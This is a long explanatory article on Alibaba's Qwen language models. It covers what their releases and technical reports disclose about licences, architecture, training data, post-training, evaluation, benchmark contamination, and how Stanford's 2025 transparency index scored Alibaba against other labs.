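# Alibaba's Qwen models: what the technical reports disclose and how executives justify open weights

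## What does Alibaba make public when it releases a Qwen model?

Qwen is a family of large language models that Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, launched in 2023. It now includes general chat and reasoning models, specialised models for programming and mathematics, and "omni" models that also take in images, sound and video. Anyone can download many of these for free from Hugging Face and ModelScope, two websites that host model files. Others run only on Alibaba's servers, and customers pay to send them requests from their own software through an API. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models, with over 3 billion downloads, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

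Alibaba usually calls the downloadable models "open source". Under stricter definitions, an open-source model must also come with enough code and information about the training data for someone else to rebuild it, so "open weights" is a more accurate term for Alibaba's releases.

### The parts of a release

The weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model offline, train it further on private data, compress it to fit a smaller machine or study its internal workings. An API customer can do little of this and depends on the developer to keep the service running. The weights come with a short configuration file that lists the number of layers, their width and similar settings, which software needs to assemble the network before loading the weights. The licence sets out what people may legally do with these files, most importantly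 whether they may make money from them.

Alibaba released Qwen2.5 both as base models and as post-trained versions. Base models have only been through pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then makes the model an assistant. For Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter model of August 2026, the release log lists only a post-trained version, so researchers can't compare it with its base model to see what post-training changed.

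A technical report is the developer's own paper on how it built a model and how the model scored. Outsiders can learn the reasons for the developer's choices and what it tried without success only if the report includes them, because the weights don't show either. If outsiders had the training data, they could search it for copyrighted books or leaked test questions. With the training code as well, and a great deal of money, they could try to rebuild the model. Alibaba's releases don't go that far. In the licence for one 2026 model, Qwen defines the "Software" as weights, parameters, configuration files, inference code (the code for running a model) and documentation, but not training data or training code. Alibaba does publish some training software, such as FlashQLA, a library that speeds up one type of layer in training.

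### The release record

In the table, B stands for billions of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.

| Model | Weights | Licence | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 72B (2024) | Public | Apache 2.0, except 3B (Qwen Research) and 72B (Qwen) | Technical report |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus (2024) | Closed, API only | None for weights | Same report, in part |
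| Qwen3, 0.6B to 235B (2025) | Public | Apache 2.0 | Technical report |
| Qwen3-Max (2025) | Closed, API only | None for weights | Announcement; data and methods undisclosed |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B to 397B (February–March 2026) | Public | Apache 2.0 | Blog post, model cards |
| Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026) | Public, in a text-only version | Custom Qwen3.8-Max licence | Blog post, model card |
| Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Closed | None for weights | Blog post |

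Alibaba sometimes describes a model in a technical report without releasing its weights. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the Qwen team extended the closed Turbo model to handle long documents, in four stages of up to 262,144 tokens (the units of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads). But the architecture table covers only the open-weight models. The size of Qwen2.5-Plus appeared only in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), where a comparison table lists 271 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for any one token. The table's caption includes Plus among "open-source baselines", though Alibaba had never released its weights.

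In 2026 Alibaba did the reverse, releasing weights without a full report. Qwen's code repository lists citations for Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8-Max, and all of them are blog posts. Outsiders have had to cite blog posts too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a technical report for Qwen3 but a blog post for Qwen3.5. The Qwen team did write longer papers that year, but about branches of the model family. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, documented a programming model in March, and Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, covered an omni model in April. Another omni paper, *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), followed in September. The most useful of the four here is *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), an August paper about a mid-sized model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in which the team tested the design it would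 use for Qwen4.

### The Max tier: closed, open, closed

Alibaba calls its largest models Max. Until August 2026, customers could use them only through the API (Lv, 2026, *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*). *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* noted that the weights of the one-trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max were unavailable, "like Alibaba's other Max models". In the first half of 2026, Alibaba seemed to retreat further from open weights. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max as closed, while the smaller Qwen3.6 models remained free to download.

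Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max at the start of August and published its weights on 12 August under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls it "the first Max-tier model with downloadable weights". According to Qwen's model card, only the paid version offers image input, built-in tools and the option of answering without a reasoning phase.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, after a limited preview that began on the 11th, but did not release the weights. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported the same day that Alibaba had promised to release small and medium-sized Qwen4 models in stages. The older Qwen3.8-Max remains available to download.

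Some press coverage has confused this sequence. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) carried the summary line "Unlike earlier Qwen flagships, its weights stay closed", but only one earlier Max model was open. The slip is understandable, because the Qwen team also uses "flagship" for the largest model in an open series, such as Qwen2.5-72B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. Forkast made a related mistake in August when it described the Qwen3.8-Max licence as a retreat from the Apache 2.0 terms of "previous iterations". Smaller Qwen models had those terms, but earlier Max models had no public weights to license, so even a restrictive licence made the Max tier more open.

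Qwen licences differ in how much they restrict use. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, alter and sell a model, with few conditions beyond keeping the legal notices. The older "Qwen" licence, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, requires a company to get permission once its product passes 100 million monthly users. With Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba restricted its competitors instead. eWeek reported that firms that sell access to models, or that sell AI assistants for work, need a separate licence if their aggregate revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12-month period.

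Flash-Next, a far smaller model, has stricter terms in one respect. Its Qwen Community License 1.0 requires the same two kinds of business to get a separate licence before any commercial use, whatever their revenue, though it exempts purely internal use. So a small hosting company could sell access to the 2.4-trillion-parameter model without a separate licence, but would need one for the 125-billion-parameter Flash-Next. The Next Web's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) raised the concern that a model with such terms might not qualify for an exemption in the EU's AI Act, which lifts two documentation duties for models under a free and open-source licence.

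### What the weights reveal about the architecture

Of all the parts of Qwen, outsiders know the architecture best, because anyone with the weights and the configuration file can read most of it directly. The changes between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 show how much outsiders can learn this way.

Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are both transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention step, in which a token gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. The attention step turns each token's vector x into a query, a key and a value. Qwen2.5 computed each of these as Wx + b, where W is a learned matrix and b is a learned constant, the "QKV bias". The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score that determines how much the first token draws on the second. With the bias included,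 this product expands into four terms, only one of which depends on the content of both tokens. The team removed b in Qwen3, which leaves only that term.

It also added QK-Norm, which rescales every query and key vector to a standard size before the model multiplies them. Without some such control, the vectors can grow during training until the scores become so extreme that a token attends almost entirely to one other token, which can make training unstable. With QK-Norm, the score for vectors of 128 numbers can't exceed about 11 after the usual division by the square root of 128, not counting the model's learned scale factors. The team says it made the change to keep training stable.

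Two more changes concern the larger Qwen3 models, which use a mixture of experts. In this design, many small networks, called experts, replace the single feed-forward network in a layer, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 64 routed experts, eight of them active at a time, plus eight shared experts that process every token. The usual argument for shared experts is that they can learn what all text has in common, so the other experts don't each have to. Qwen2.5 kept the shared experts, but Qwen3 dropped them. It has 128 experts with eight active at a time, so the router allocates all the expert capacity. Qwen3.8-Max has a shared expert again. It has 512 experts per layer and uses ten routed experts plus the shared one for each token.

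The remaining change is global-batch load balancing. Without correction, a router tends to send most of its input to a few experts, so developers add a penalty for uneven use. If the training software computes that penalty separately for each small group of texts, even a group containing only computer code must be spread over all the experts, and none can specialise in code. Computing the penalty over the whole batch, across all the machines, requires even use only on average. This allows experts to specialise, which is the team's stated aim.

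An outsider can confirm three of these four changes by opening the files. The bias terms are missing, the normalisation parameters are there, and no layer has a shared expert. The fourth change, the load-balancing method, shaped the weights but isn't visible in them, so outsiders know about it only because the team described it. They also can't tell from the files how much each change helped. In the architecture section of the Qwen3 report, the team credits the changes jointly with "substantial improvements" and doesn't test them one at a time.

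### How much of the model works on each token

The names of mixture-of-experts models include two figures, the total number of parameters and the number activated for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters and activates 22 billion, or about 9%. Qwen3.8-Max activates 95 billion of its 2,400 billion parameters, or about 4%. Qwen4-Max activates 71 billion of 2,400 billion, or about 3%, according to figures from Alibaba's launch post reported in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (Park, 2026). Qwen4-Max also has a separate lookup table of 328 billion parameters, and including it in the total lowers the share to 2.6%.

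The number of active parameters roughly determines how much computation each token takes, while the total determines how much memory the model needs. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3-235B-A22B takes up 470 gigabytes and Qwen3.8-Max 4.8 terabytes. Compression can reduce these sizes severalfold, but few of the people allowed to download Qwen3.8-Max own machines that could run it.

These headline numbers are easy to check for an open model. The card for Qwen3.8-Max lists 92 layers, a layer width of 8,192 and an expert width of 2,048. In the usual layout, an expert consists of three 8,192 by 2,048 matrices, or about 50 million parameters. With 512 experts in each of the 92 layers, the experts total 2.37 trillion parameters, nearly the whole advertised total. Each token uses eleven experts per layer, or about 51 billion parameters across all layers. Most of the other 44 billion active parameters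 are in the attention layers and vocabulary tables.

Nobody outside Alibaba can repeat this calculation for Qwen4-Max because the model has no public configuration file. Alibaba has described the architecture only in outline. Three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, which compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at every token. The fourth uses a form of sparse attention that selects only the most relevant blocks of text. Four parallel channels with learned gates carry information between layers, and the lookup table adds information about short token sequences at the second layer. Park notes that the team published no detailed formulas for these parts.

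Flash-Next has the same four components, and the evidence for that model is good. Its weights are public, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives the equations and tests individual choices on small trial models. A trial model with Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers averaged 53.8% on nine benchmarks, against 49.9% for one with full attention throughout. The team also raised the learning rate to four times its best value to provoke instability. The previous design with its old training algorithm had 183 sudden jumps in error per 10,000 steps, while the new design with the new algorithm had none.

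Alibaba also reports that Qwen4-Max trained without a single such jump, but the only evidence it gives is one curve. The horizontal axis shows the percentage of training completed, so readers can't tell how many tokens the model saw. It's reasonable to guess that Qwen4-Max is a scaled-up Flash-Next, but the settings could differ in ways that matter at nearly twenty times the size, and nobody outside Alibaba can check without the weights. Куликова reported in *Alibaba впервые выложила в открытый доступ ИИ-модель семейства Qwen4* that by early December Alibaba had put its first open Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on Hugging Face. Its name indicates 35 billion parameters, about one seventieth of the Max backbone.

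## What do the Qwen reports say about data, training and evaluation?

Outsiders can read much of a Qwen model's architecture from its files, but they depend on the Qwen team's writing to learn what text it was trained on and how. The team's fullest accounts, the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* and the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, explain many methods clearly and give detailed test settings. Neither gives enough detail about the training data for a reader to tell how much of it is code, books or machine-written text.

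### Where the training text comes from

The team trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for Qwen2, and Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. Coverage grew from 29 languages in Qwen2.5 to 119 languages and dialects in Qwen3. For both models, the team used older Qwen models to write, clean or sort much of the text.

The Qwen team used Qwen2 models to score the quality of candidate training texts for Qwen2.5, then filtered out the weaker ones. The Qwen2.5 Technical Report doesn't give the scoring criteria, the cut-off or the fraction of text removed. The team used the same models to sort text by subject. It concluded that e-commerce, social media and entertainment take up too much of the web, often as repetitive or machine-generated pages, so it used less text on those subjects and more on technology, science and academic research. The report doesn't give percentages for any of these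 subjects, before or after the change.

Qwen3 was trained on twice as much text as Qwen2.5, and some of it came from PDFs, which are hard to turn into clean text. The team had Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, transcribe a large collection of "PDF-like documents", and then had Qwen2.5 clean up the result. This yielded trillions of tokens. Qwen2.5 and its mathematics and programming versions wrote trillions more, in the form of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code snippets. The team doesn't give an exact figure for either source, so synthetic text could be a tenth of the Qwen3 data or nearly half. It also doesn't say whose documents it transcribed.

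The team then labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety. It says it used these labels to tune the data mix at the level of individual texts, whereas developers usually tune by source, for example by taking more from one website and less from another. It compared small trial models trained on different mixes to choose the mix for the large models. This is probably the most interesting idea in the data section, but the team left out the details needed to reuse it, including the size of the trial models, their scores and the weights used in the final mix.

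The data sections give exact shares only for the length of texts. In the last stage of Qwen3's pre-training, 75% of the long-document data consisted of texts of 16,384 to 32,768 tokens, and the rest was shorter. The reports don't break the data down by language, so a developer building a Swahili product can't look up how much Swahili the model was trained on. They also name few sources. For Qwen2.5's fine-tuning data, the team mentions code from GitHub but otherwise refers to "public datasets", school problem collections and question-and-answer websites. Neither report gives the licences of the training texts.

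### Pre-training

Qwen3's pre-training had three stages. In the first stage, the team trained every model on over 30 trillion tokens of general text, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. The second stage used about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens, with a larger proportion of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text, though the team doesn't say how much larger. The team also lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, faster than in the first stage.

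The third stage trained the models to handle long documents, using hundreds of billions of tokens in sequences of 32,768. The models track each token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. The team slowed most of these rotations by raising their base from 10,000 to 1,000,000, which keeps distant positions distinguishable. Two other techniques extend the usable length another fourfold when the model runs, without extra training.

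To pick learning rates and batch sizes, the team first trained many smaller models and studied how the best settings change with model size and data size. For Qwen2.5, these trials included models with 44 million to 14 billion parameters. The results would save other developers a lot of money, but neither report contains the fitted formulas or the final pre-training settings.

The reports also omit total training compute. Outsiders can estimate it for the main pre-training run with a common rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. That gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Qwen3-235B-A22B and 7.8 × 10²⁴ for Qwen2.5-72B, so the newer model probably took less computation despite training on twice as much data. The estimate excludes trial models, failed runs, transcribing PDFs and generating trillions of synthetic tokens, which could add substantially to the total.

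### Post-training

The Qwen2.5 Technical Report is more exact about post-training. The team fine-tuned the models on over a million example responses, going through them twice while lowering the learning rate from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁷. It then used about 150,000 pairs of good and bad responses to train the models to prefer the good ones (direct preference optimization). In the last stage, the models generated eight responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model scored them. The report doesn't include the examples, but a developer with similar data could copy much of the method.

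For Qwen3, the team gives fewer settings but explains more of the reasoning behind each of four stages. The first, a "cold start", gets the model used to reasoning at length before it answers. The team collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of test cases. It used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to remove problems whose answers are hard to check and those that model could solve without step-by-step reasoning. QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, then generated several solutions to each remaining problem. The team removed solutions that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed, among others, and fine-tuned the model on a selection of the rest. It doesn't give the size of this selection but says it's better to keep it small.

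The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and an algorithm called GRPO makes the more successful attempts at each problem more likely. The team used only 3,995 problems. Over 170 training steps, Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on AIME 2024, a 30-question American mathematics competition, rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. The team attributes the gain partly to large batches and many attempts per problem, but doesn't give the batch size, the number of attempts or the problems themselves, so nobody else can repeat the run.

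In the third stage, the team taught the model to answer without reasoning when the user asks. It fine-tuned the model on responses with and without reasoning, using a short flag in the prompt to select between them. As a useful side effect, the model can also answer from unfinished reasoning, which the team says it never trained the model to do. If the reasoning gets too long, software can cut it off and insert an instruction to answer immediately.

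The fourth stage is reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, such as following instructions and using tools. Fixed rules score some responses. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores others against a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores the rest.

The last two stages also lowered some scores. Between stage two and stage four, Qwen3-32B's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 73.0 to 85.0, but its score fell from 83.8 to 81.4 on AIME 2024 and from 68.4 to 65.7 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The team guesses that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model on hard problems, and says it accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. The disclosure is valuable because outsiders would need the intermediate versions of the model to measure the loss themselves.

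Only Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, each the largest of its type, went through all four stages. The team made the six smaller models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of the larger two. A small model first learns from finished responses by a large one. Then it writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each next token closer to the large model's. This gives the small model feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning often gives a single score for a whole response.

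The team compared the two methods on mathematics and programming problems, starting from the same partly trained Qwen3-8B:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | not given |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 17,920 |
| Distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better with a tenth of the GPU hours. The team doesn't name the type of GPU, and the comparison seems to leave out the hours spent training the large model. That omission hardly matters for a company that already has the large model, as Alibaba does, but a developer without one would have to use somebody else's.

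### Training details for the 2026 models

Qwen has disclosed much less about Qwen3.8-Max. The "Training Stage" entry on Qwen's model card reads only "Pre-training & Post-training", and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* listed the training data and methods as undisclosed when the model came out in August.

The main exception is a reinforcement learning result reported in The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks...* The team greatly expanded the number of training environments, the simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks, and included work that takes several days. Its internal index of more than ten benchmarks rose from 0.474 to 0.725. Scores peaked at about 4,000 environments, then dipped slightly. The levelling off is helpful to know about, but the team built the index itself, and the figure of 4,000 is hard to interpret without the environments.

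About Qwen4-Max's training, Alibaba has disclosed little beyond the single curve in its launch post.

### Evaluation

The Qwen team describes its tests much more fully than its data. For Qwen3's base models, it lists 15 public benchmarks and how many worked examples each prompt contained, and says it tested every model with the same software. Qwen3-235B-A22B beat the base version of DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on 14 of the 15. For the post-trained models, the team gives the sampling settings, the maximum response length and the number of attempts per question. On the AIME math tests, for instance, a score is the average of 64 attempts at each problem. The tables include many results unfavorable to Qwen. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, beat Qwen3-235B-A22B on 15 of 23 tests.

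Anyone with enough computing power can therefore reproduce most of the open models' scores, at least approximately, but some details make this harder. On two multilingual benchmarks, the team used an apparently random "10% of the original data" without identifying the questions. When testing Qwen3 in reasoning mode on LiveCodeBench, it removed an instruction to return only the program, without saying whether competing models got the edited prompt. On a tool-use benchmark, however, it took some competitors' scores from the public leaderboard and used the higher of two results, which favours the competitors.

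The Qwen2.5 team built its own sets of questions in English and Chinese because it considered public benchmarks insufficient. Some results were unfavourable, with Qwen2.5-72B scoring 37 in Chinese instruction following against 49 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the questions, people outside Alibaba can't rerun the tests or judge what the scores measure.

### Had the models already seen the test questions?

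A model can score well on a public benchmark because its training data contained the questions. To prevent such contamination, the Qwen2.5 team removed a training text if it shared a sequence of at least 13 tokens with a test question and the sequence was at least 60% as long as the shorter of the two texts. For a question of 40 tokens, a matching sequence of 24 tokens would be enough. The rule can't catch a question of 12 tokens or fewer, and it would probably miss a translated or reworded copy. The team also doesn't list the benchmarks it checked against. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* has a section analysing contamination, but the main text of the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 reports has none, and the team gives no removal rule for Qwen3's pre-training data.

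Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether the rule had worked. They gave models the first part of each benchmark question and checked whether they completed the rest word for word. A model that is good at mathematics but hasn't memorized the question should rarely be able to do this, because a question can continue in many ways. The table shows the percentage of questions each model completed exactly when given the first 60%.

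| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 42.2 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 33.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6 | 48.2 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Qwen models completed many questions from the older tests and none from the two newest. Llama, from the US company Meta, completed very few of either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly after seeing only 60% of each question. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in the training data, often with solutions. Wu and colleagues don't allege that Alibaba put them there on purpose. They point out that websites such as GitHub host benchmark questions with answers, which are very hard to remove from a web-scale collection. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of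 Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that Qwen2.5 could reconstruct old mathematics questions, while Llama could reconstruct almost none.

The test works much less well on post-trained models. The post-trained Qwen3-14B completed only 7.4% of the MATH-500 questions, compared with 43.6% for its base version, perhaps because an assistant tends to respond to a fragment instead of continuing it. Since Alibaba released no base version of Qwen3.8-Max, a low score would be weak evidence about that model.

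### What contamination explains

How much the contamination matters is more disputed, and the dispute began with an experiment on random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed reward signals, reports that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2, another open model, improved little or got worse.

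Wu and colleagues think random rewards helped Qwen recall answers it had memorised. GRPO limits how far a single update can change a token's probability, typically to within 20% of the old value. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random updates in both directions roughly cancel out. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect and training raises the token's probability on average. Random rewards therefore make tokens that were already likely even more likely, and on MATH-500 these include the memorised answers.

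To test this, they generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, showed no reliable gain with random rewards, and collapsed with inverted rewards. They conclude that this rules out mathematical skill as the explanation. That conclusion seems too strong to me. Long random calculations differ from competition problems in more ways than novelty, and the mechanism depends only on the model being confident, whether from memory or skill.

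Other studies put more weight on Qwen's skill. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) accepts that Qwen2.5 may have been trained on the mathematics benchmarks, but reports that models also did well, with no sign of contamination, on some tasks in a logic benchmark called KOR-Bench. A third explanation is that random rewards reinforce Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, because the competing studies used different prompts, limits and models.

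Qwen3's scores on newer questions also suggest that memorisation explains only part of its performance. The Qwen team reported that Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 85.7 on AIME 2024 and 81.5 on AIME 2025, a smaller drop than those of DeepSeek-R1 (79.8 to 70.0) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (92.0 to 86.7). When Wu and colleagues gave smaller Qwen3 models the first 60% of each AIME 2025 question, the models couldn't complete any of them. So it's reasonable to distrust Qwen's MATH-500 scores while accepting that the larger models are good at mathematics.

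Researchers could settle much of this if they had the training data. They could search it for each MATH-500 question, count the copies and see which came with solutions. They could also train two small models, one with those texts and one without, to measure how much difference the texts make. With only the weights, they have to infer what was in the data from the model's behaviour. If a model completes a question word for word, that is good evidence that it saw the question. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that it didn't, since it may have seen a reworded version.

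The lack of data also makes it hard to check whether Alibaba distilled American models, as three US security agencies alleged on 8 September 2026. They accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and three other Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). The Qwen team says the synthetic text in its pre-training data came from Qwen models, but the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* says only that the instructions in some of Qwen2.5's fine-tuning data came from "LLMs", which it doesn't name.

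## How do outside researchers rate Qwen's disclosure against DeepSeek's and US labs'?

In December 2025, researchers from Stanford and other US universities rated Alibaba's disclosure for the first time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave the company 26 points out of 100 for Qwen3, below DeepSeek (32), OpenAI (35), Anthropic (46) and the average of about 41. OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher than Alibaba even though they kept the weights of their rated models closed, because most of the index has little to do with how a company built its model. On the part that does, Alibaba scored higher than both.

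### How the index works

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company gets one point for each indicator that its public documents satisfy, and all indicators count equally. Thirty-four cover what went into the model (data, computing power, methods), 30 cover the model itself (size, abilities, risks, release) and 36 cover its use after release.

The team rated 13 companies, each on the model that was its flagship in May 2025. Two people independently scored every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then respond to its draft scores, and these responses raised the final total by almost ten points on average.

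Stanford CRFM (2025), the centre that hosts the index, says that OpenAI, Google, Meta, IBM and three other companies submitted their own reports, while the index team compiled the reports for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and three more. Companies that wrote their own reports could disclose new facts in them, and they scored about twice as high on average as the others. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to their drafts, but mention no response from Alibaba.

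The team may also have missed some of Alibaba's documents, despite an extra round of searching by a Chinese speaker. It searched once by hand and once with an AI agent, and for Alibaba each search found information that the other had missed on 16 indicators. So Alibaba's 26 points are closer to a minimum than the totals of companies that filled in the forms themselves.

### The scores

The table converts the published percentages into points. The row above the total combines data processing, methods, other resources (cost and staff organisation) and accountability.

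| Area (indicators) | Alibaba, Qwen3 | DeepSeek, R1 | Meta, Llama 4 | OpenAI, o3 | Google, Gemini 2.5 | Anthropic, Claude 4 | IBM, Granite 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition (12) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Data properties (5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Compute (9) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Model information (4) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Model access (4) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
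| Capabilities (4) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Risks (5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Model mitigations (5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Release (8) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Usage data (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Impact (7) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Post-deployment monitoring (7) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Model behaviour policy (4) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
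| Acceptable use policy (5) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Downstream mitigations (5) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Four smaller areas (11) | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| **Total (100)** | **26** | **32** | **31** | **35** | **41** | **46** | **95** |

Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives the evidence and reasoning behind each of Alibaba's scores. These are the 26 indicators on which the company got a point:

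| Part of the index | Indicators satisfied |
|---|---|
| Inputs (6 of 34) | Synthetic data sources; purpose of synthetic data; data size; compute provider; training stages; objectives of each stage |
| Model (12 of 30) | Basic properties; detailed architecture; models it derives from; open weights; agent protocols; abilities targeted in post-training; capability evaluations; versioning policy; change log; roadmap; distribution channels; terms of use |
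| Use (8 of 36) | Intended style of response; visible reasoning; protections for outside developers; protections for enterprise customers; permitted users; permitted uses; enforcement of use rules; commitments to governments |

These points vary a lot in value. Alibaba earned one point for publishing the weights and one for naming the protocol that lets Qwen3 work with outside tools. The roadmap point rests partly on a plan to release QwQ-Max under Apache 2.0, although Alibaba published no Max-tier weights until August 2026. The index credits an announced plan whether or not the company carries it out.

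### Why a long description of the data scored zero

The first indicator, "Data acquisition methods", shows how the scoring works. Alibaba got no point for it, even though the Qwen3 report has a whole section on pre-training data. The standard asks "Which of the following data acquisition methods does the developer use" and lists seven:

- taking existing public datasets
- crawling the web
- using data from the company's own products
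- licensing data from others
- having people create or annotate data
- generating data with models
- any other method

Stanford's sample answer is only two sentences long. It names the three methods an imaginary company uses and rules out two others.

The Qwen3 passage is much longer but clearly confirms only one of the seven methods, generating data with models. It explains how the team transcribed PDFs but not how the team got them. For most of the 36 trillion tokens, a reader can't tell whether Alibaba crawled the text, bought it or took it from its own shopping sites. The scorers concluded that Alibaba "does not make methods for acquiring pretraining data adequately clear".

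That seems fair, especially because the same file contains hints of other data sources. The privacy policy of Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chatbot, lets the company use "de-identified user content" to improve its models. Alibaba also appears to have signed a data licensing deal with the state broadcaster China Media Group, though Stanford found nothing about licensed data in Alibaba's own documentation.

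This indicator is scored yes or no, so OpenAI and DeepSeek also got zero, even though both were somewhat clearer. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes a sentence naming public internet data, data from partners, and data from users, human trainers and researchers. DeepSeek said it trained the base model for R1 only on web pages and e-books. It lost the point partly because it didn't say whether it had collected the e-books itself or used an existing dataset.

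The scorers weren't always this strict. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* awards DeepSeek two points for data processing, based on a general policy statement about filtering out hate speech, pornography, spam and personal information. Alibaba got neither point for its longer account of how it labelled its training text, because it didn't give the specific methods. DeepSeek's statement isn't obviously more specific, so two points of its six-point lead over Alibaba are debatable.

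### What changes if only the technical indicators count

The index treats transparency as public access to many kinds of information, including a company's customers, whistleblower policy and government contracts. A regulator or business customer could reasonably want this information, but a researcher who wants to know how a model was built, or to experiment on it, needs other things.

The table below adds up the scores on the 40 indicators for data acquisition, data processing, data properties, compute, methods, model information and model access. It leaves out cost, staff organisation, capabilities, risks, mitigations, release and everything about use. The scores for Google and OpenAI are ranges because the paper's chart of scores by area omits the smallest areas, so their points in those areas have to be inferred from the totals.

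| Company | 40 technical indicators | Other 60 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 40 | 55 |
| DeepSeek | 16 | 16 |
| Meta | 12 | 19 |
| Alibaba | 11 | 15 |
| Google | 10–12 | 29–31 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 1–3 | 32–34 |

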